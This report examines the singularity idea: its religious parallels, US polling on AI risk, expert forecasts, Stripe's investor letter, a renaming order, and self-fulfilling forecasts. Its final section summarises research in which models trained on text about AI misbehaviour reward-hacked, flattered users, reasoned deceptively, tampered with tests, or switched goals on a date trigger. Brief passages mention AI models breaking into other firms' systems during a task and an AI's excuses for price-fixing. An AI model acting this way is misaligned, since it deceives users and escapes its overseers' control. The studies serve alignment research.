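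In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci thinks that the resemblance between singularity forecasts and apocalyptic visions counts against the forecasts, because no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. If 200 prophets have predicted an apocalypse and all of them were wrong, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next one a 1 in 202 chance of being right.

But the rule applies only if the next prophet is like the others. Geraci concedes that extending a trend in measured progress is more promising than reporting a vision in the night, though he says that exponential growth cannot last. The record of past predictions is even less informative about extinction, because anyone alive to check a prediction of extinction will find that it has not come true.

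The resemblance is more useful for explaining why weak evidence persuades people. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will turn 97 in 2045, so he might just live to see the end of death he forecasts if he looks after his health. The manual that Gray reviewed tells readers they can "live long enough to live forever". Someone who badly wants this may accept a curve that they would question if it predicted something they cared less about. A familiar plot also makes gaps in the argument easier to miss, such as the one between faster chips and a working copy of a human mind.

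Kurzweil replies that he started from data on computing power, which has grown exponentially for a long time, and that his critics wrongly expect progress to follow a straight line. This is a good answer about computing power, but the data do not support the idea that the dead will be resurrected.

A religious label can also make people too sceptical. The novelist Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. People who treat that joke as a sufficient rebuttal won't examine the returns ratio.

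### Whether the comparison fits Good

Good's argument has much less in common with apocalyptic prophecy. The 1965 paper predicts a sudden break in history, and its opening claim about human survival sounds a little like a promise of salvation. But it does not treat the body as a prison, offer anyone a new one, or promise that the dead will return. Unlike most apocalyptic prophets, Good was also unsure how the story would end.

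Geraci and Robinson mention Good only among the early claims and credit Moravec and Kurzweil with giving the movement its direction. Good drew on science fiction, which he thought people should take seriously. Whether machines can speed up their own improvement does not depend on whether Kurzweil is right about uploading.

Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse*, published by the Social Science Research Council, extends the comparison to people who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, and describes the machine they imagine as "quasi-magical". This is a big stretch, because a catastrophe with no heaven after it matches only the destructive half of an apocalypse. Nuclear war matches that half too, and it is a real danger despite its resemblance to the Book of Revelation.

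### AI as an ordinary tool

Stories in which AI is a servant or an appliance are at least as old as the frightening ones. In Homer's *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus is served by intelligent golden maidens that he built. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat, to illustrate that Japanese fiction shows intelligent machines as friends or tools more often than Western fiction does.

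On Geraci's account, this friendlier view also has religious roots. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in manufactured objects, and Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. In 1928, some people offered prayers to a golden automaton built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession. Dismissing views of AI because of their religious origins would therefore mean dismissing this one as well.

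The Western version has its own plot: a new machine arrives, people panic, and then they get used to it and wonder why they worried. This has happened often enough that people can believe it about the next machine with very little evidence. The story is also comforting to anyone who would rather not change their plans. Lanier's proposal to treat AI as a tool does not depend on this plot. But anyone who uses it as a forecast has to explain why AI models broke into other companies' systems while carrying out a task, which no earlier appliance has done.

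Bishop's humanity gap also resembles the religious belief that only humans have souls. Michael Anissimov, who defends the idea of the singularity, accused the Bringsjords of starting from a similar feeling that humans are special and then looking for arguments to support it. That may be true of some critics, but it does not refute Bishop, just as MacLeod's joke does not refute Good. Bishop's Dancing with Pixies argument, for example, does not depend on souls.

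## How the idea has shaped expectations

The singularity could be an old and familiar story and still not have changed what anyone expects of AI. A person who fears losing control to machines may have got the idea from Kurzweil, *The Terminator*, or a news report about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Polls can measure the fear but not its source. Experiments can test whether a particular story changes people's minds, but researchers have run only a few.

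### What the public expects

Most recent polls about AI's future are American, and they cover control or extinction rather than the singularity. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults to rate the likelihood of several predictions. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) reports that 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore", and 53% said the same about AI destroying humanity. But 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer.

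However, 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since 63% thought a loss of control likely, at least 24% must have called both predictions likely. Some may have used "somewhat likely" for a chance well below one half, which would let them call two opposite predictions likely. Others probably agreed with whatever statement they were shown. The 53% figure is therefore poor evidence that most Americans expect AI to kill them.

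Pollsters who asked about extinction in other ways got lower numbers. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Politico's pollsters offered several levels of risk, and 17% of people chose "almost certainly", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Blaze's *Poll*, 2026). When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about a list of possible harms, a third of people saw a high risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

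| Poll | Date | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk that it will | 37% |
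| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence of change than the table, in which fear appears to halve and then partly recover. These polls suggest that the public has become more pessimistic about AI. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a Quinnipiac phone poll of 1,397 adults from March 2026, in which 55% said that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier.

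Many of these opinions are probably not firm. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or gave no answer. In the ABC poll a month later, nearly everyone gave an opinion, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% good.

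People also worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports, from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. One possible explanation is that worries about work cause much of the pessimism, and stories about superintelligence less of it. Another is that people who already dislike AI are more willing to believe it will take jobs.

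People think better of AI's effect on themselves than on society. Half of those in the ABC poll said it was good for them personally. Their view of its effect on everyone else must come partly from something other than their own experience, possibly stories, news reports or sympathy for people whose jobs are threatened. People also often rate their own finances above the national economy, so the gap is not unique to AI.

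Expecting extinction hardly seems to change how people vote. Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. About 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and named AI, while 25% thought it likely but did not. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction therefore named AI, barely more than among voters in general. Either people do not really believe the answer they gave, or they see nothing a politician could do about it.

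### The public and the experts

AI experts expect bigger changes from AI than the public does, which suggests that the singularity story has not shaped the public's expectations more than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts on a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts expected AI to reach 8.06 by 2040, and the public expected 7.25.

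Level 10 is the closest outcome in these surveys to a singularity, which Vinge also compared with the rise of humankind. On average, experts gave it an 11% chance of happening by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Those chances are high for an event on that scale, but both groups thought an impact like electricity's was more likely.

Compared with experts, the public expects less change from AI and less benefit. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, as did 69.8% of superforecasters, compared with 42% of the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found even less optimism when it asked 1,330 American adults about the next ten years, with 17% expecting a positive effect and 42% a negative one.

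Experts' dates for human-level AI have moved little. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of an even chance by 2040 to 2050. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and expected it in 2050 if it does. That survey used a much stricter definition, which requires a system to beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Both estimates are close to 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The surveys cannot show whether Kurzweil influenced the experts or they looked at the same trends in computing.

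The panel may also be too cautious. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

That panel includes economists and policy researchers. The largest published survey of AI researchers alone is older. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. On one version of the question, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates.

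The 5% is a probability, while the 33% is the share of the public who see a high risk, so comparing them doesn't show that films have frightened people. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If that chance counts as a high risk, as many people would say, researchers in 2023 were at least as worried as the public in 2026.

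### Whether stories change minds

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of New York Times articles, up to 2016, and found that optimistic coverage of AI was consistently more common than pessimistic coverage, though worries about losing control of AI became more common towards the end of the period.

The British public knew the frightening stories about AI. For the 2019 paper *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal described four hopes about AI and four matching fears to 1,078 people in Britain. Only two of the eight, AI making life easier and AI extending life, caused more excitement than concern. The idea that AI would become more powerful than humans was the best known after stories about automation. It was therefore widespread before language models were, though the survey doesn't show that hearing it had made anyone more afraid.

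In a 2025 paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from problems that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, as critics of the argument for fear often say. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then asked about their worries. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

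This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary people are distracted from other worries. It is weaker evidence about politics, because parliaments have limited time for legislation, whereas survey respondents can be very worried about every issue listed. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, not to years of coverage.

A longer argument can have a larger effect, at least on people who came to hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised objections with him for about 35 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same questions before and after.

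The median answer for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range afterwards. The average rose by 6 points; the median shift looks larger because the survey offered only seven ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This pattern is consistent with the arguments themselves changing people's estimates, because they would be new only to the newcomers. But newcomers might also be more eager to agree with a speaker they have just heard.

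The study had no comparison group and no follow-up survey a month later. Its two authors were the speaker and the moderator, so they had an interest in the result. People who attend a talk with that title are also unlikely to be typical. In a 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 93% of this audience before Soares spoke.

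Evidence about fiction is thinner. For a 2018 paper, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked Americans about autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The link was two or three times as strong among people who were asked about the films first, so reminding people of a story can evidently affect the opinion they give a minute later. But the films may not have caused the opposition, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about them. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to watch *The Terminator* or a film without robots, then question them again some months later.

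### What people want governments to do

People who worry about AI tend to want stricter rules, whatever the source of their worry. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Random variation lets researchers work out how much each feature affects people's choices.

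Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). Their preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Respondents in every country favored safety, although the effect in China was small enough to be due to chance. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

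In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. The experiment randomised the proposals but not people's fears, so it does not show that frightening people would make them want stricter rules. It also covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, none of which requires a superintelligence.

American polls show a similar pattern, though the results again depend on the wording. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, mainly because most think the country has to keep up with China and also hope for medical discoveries.

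Most people surveyed already wanted more AI regulation before the summer, when Musk repeated his January claim that the singularity had begun and Altman made a similar one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, which finished in March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the ABC poll in October, after the announcements, break-ins and resignations, two-thirds said it was not doing enough. The questions were not identical, but the difference should have been larger if the summer's events had transformed opinion.

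### Stripe's new year

Company founders who believe in the singularity can act on it more directly than voters can. Stripe handles payments for more than five million businesses. In a letter to investors on 19 August 2026, its founders wrote, "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", and added that the company had operated on that basis ever since (Stripe (2026)). In Kahn's version of the quote, the founders announced that the world "had entered the singularity". The original wording is more modest because it presents the singularity as an assumption the company chose to make.

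The founders called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and distanced themselves from prophecies about the end of the world. They used it in its accelerating-change sense, to describe long-run trends that had turned sharply upwards, especially the number of new firms. Stripe told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year and that the number of companies incorporating through its service had more than doubled. The typical new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

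Stripe's customers are an unusual sample of the economy. They include 88% of the companies on a Forbes list of fifty leading AI businesses, and Stripe concedes in its letter that innovative firms are more likely to choose it. A boom among AI start-ups would look like a turning point in history to Stripe, even if it had barely affected most of the economy.

The effect of the decision on what the founders did is harder to determine. In the letter, they announced Stripe's largest purchase so far, of OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) puts the price at more than $8 billion, mostly in stock. The founders also argued that staying private was a growing advantage in an unpredictable world.

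Both decisions also had ordinary reasons. OpenRouter's traffic had been growing by 9% a week, which would multiply it nearly ninetyfold in a year, and a payments company could want such a business without believing in the singularity. Founders of private companies also often find reasons to stay private. In *The silicon god delusion*, ftav mocked the letter for its "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". That is a fair complaint about the style, but it would be more useful to know whether Stripe's plans from December 2025 already included the same purchases, since that would mean the idea of the singularity had changed only the letter.

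### An order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites and reports. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full order. The stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the old name came into use. The newspaper describes the aim as improving the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

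The order changes the name but keeps the existing legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. A spam filter meets that definition, so it is now Super Intelligence in official American usage. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published on 6 December, still gives the old definition.

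Giella finds that agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. A State Department page describes its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and half of the twelve projects on one list have "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that from next year Congress would use the new term only for models at or near superintelligence.

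"Superintelligence" is an odd choice of word if the order was meant to reassure people. Yudkowsky and Soares use it for the machine they expect to kill everyone, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. Even Trump said "Sometimes it might be too super" while praising the name on 4 December.

Nobody has shown that the new name has changed anyone's opinion. In the ABC poll, which began ten days after the order, 57% of people called AI bad for society, but there is no matching figure from just before the order. A pollster could test the name cheaply by asking half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "Super Intelligence". It is easier to see how the name could confuse people. If Congress debated a ban on superintelligence, one side could mean a machine that nobody has built and the other could mean software in every government office.

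### How a forecast can help itself come true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described what he called the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. Jedlička uses Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers come to believe it will fail and all withdraw their money.

Forecasts about AI could speed up its development. If investors believe that machines will soon do most research, they pay for more chips and researchers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Birnbaum. A company that expects its rivals to build a superintelligence has a reason to hurry even if it would rather wait.

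There is some evidence that the idea of the singularity helped start the leading AI companies. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, a history of the field, DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, did much to bring it closer. These accounts are the best evidence that the idea has affected events, though other people might have founded similar companies a few years later without it.

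A forecast can make an event much more likely and still be too high. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion by some date is 10% if nobody expects one, plus half of whatever chance people believe in. If everyone believes a forecast of 80%, the real chance becomes 10% + 40% = 50%, which is five times what it would have been but still far below the forecast. Only a forecast of 20% would be correct once people believed it, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%.

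Belief also influences AI less than it influences banks. Frightened customers are enough to cause a bank run, but an intelligence explosion requires a returns ratio above 1. Investors can pay for more research, but their confidence does not make new ideas easier to find.

People who believe a warning may act to prevent what it predicted. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is a small example of a company acting on such a warning. If a predicted disaster never happens, the forecaster may have been wrong, or people may have heeded the forecast. Jedlička goes further and suggests that a "social singularity", an upheaval caused by people expecting the technological one, could come first. Jedlička compares this to Marx's prediction of a conflict between workers and owners. Both his followers and his enemies organised around that prediction, which changed the society it described.

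To show that a forecast helped cause the event it predicted, a researcher would need to show more than that the event followed. Donald MacKenzie's work on financial options is a good model. In 1973 economists, including Merton's son, published a formula for what an option should cost. Market prices did not fit it very well at first, but they moved closer after traders started carrying printed sheets of the formula's prices. The fit worsened again after the stock market crash of 1987. The formula became accurate as people used it, which is much stronger evidence that it influenced prices than accuracy alone.

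The equivalent for AI would be to compare companies that planned for a singularity with similar companies that did not, and to check whether the companies that planned for one invested more before their results differed. This is difficult because a new model that does well on tests raises both belief and investment. Moore's law shows another complication, because chip makers wrote the expected pace into shared plans so that their suppliers would have equipment ready on time. The smooth curve that Kurzweil extended was therefore partly a schedule that engineers worked to meet.

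### What models learn from stories about AI

Language models now learn from these stories too. They are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including novels about murderous robots and essays on why AI will deceive its makers. If a model learns from this writing how AIs behave, and then learns that it is an AI, it might behave the same way.

Researchers at Anthropic tested part of this in a January 2025 study, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by training a model on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed habit of cheating to get rewards but gave no examples of it. The model became more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and it occasionally tampered with the tests for its own code. Further training like that used for real products removed the worst of this behaviour.

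Film plots can also affect how an AI model behaves. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to have the goals of the Terminator in the second film, where the robot protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it took on the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. It had already learned both plots from ordinary text, and the date was enough to trigger the switch. This required deliberate training, so it does not show that models normally imitate the Terminator.

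Cameron Tice and colleagues ran a more general test in *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied the writing about AI in the training text. They then described situations to the models and had them choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one.

| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
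| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

Writing about dangerous AI made the models slightly more misaligned. The model trained on extra bad examples chose the misaligned answer about as often as random guessing between two answers would, which is 50% of the time. Good examples reduced misalignment by six times as much as the bad examples increased it. These differences shrank but did not disappear after the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant.

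These models are tiny compared with the ones companies sell, and choosing the right answer to a written question is easier than behaving well for hours, as Claude Fable 5's excuses for price-fixing showed. The researchers also wrote the extra documents for the experiment, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of any particular novel.

The results still suggest that developers should add good examples rather than remove most writing about AI. Removal helped less, and it would leave a model with very little information about what it is. Developers can add the good examples themselves, without asking novelists or safety researchers to stop writing about bad ones.
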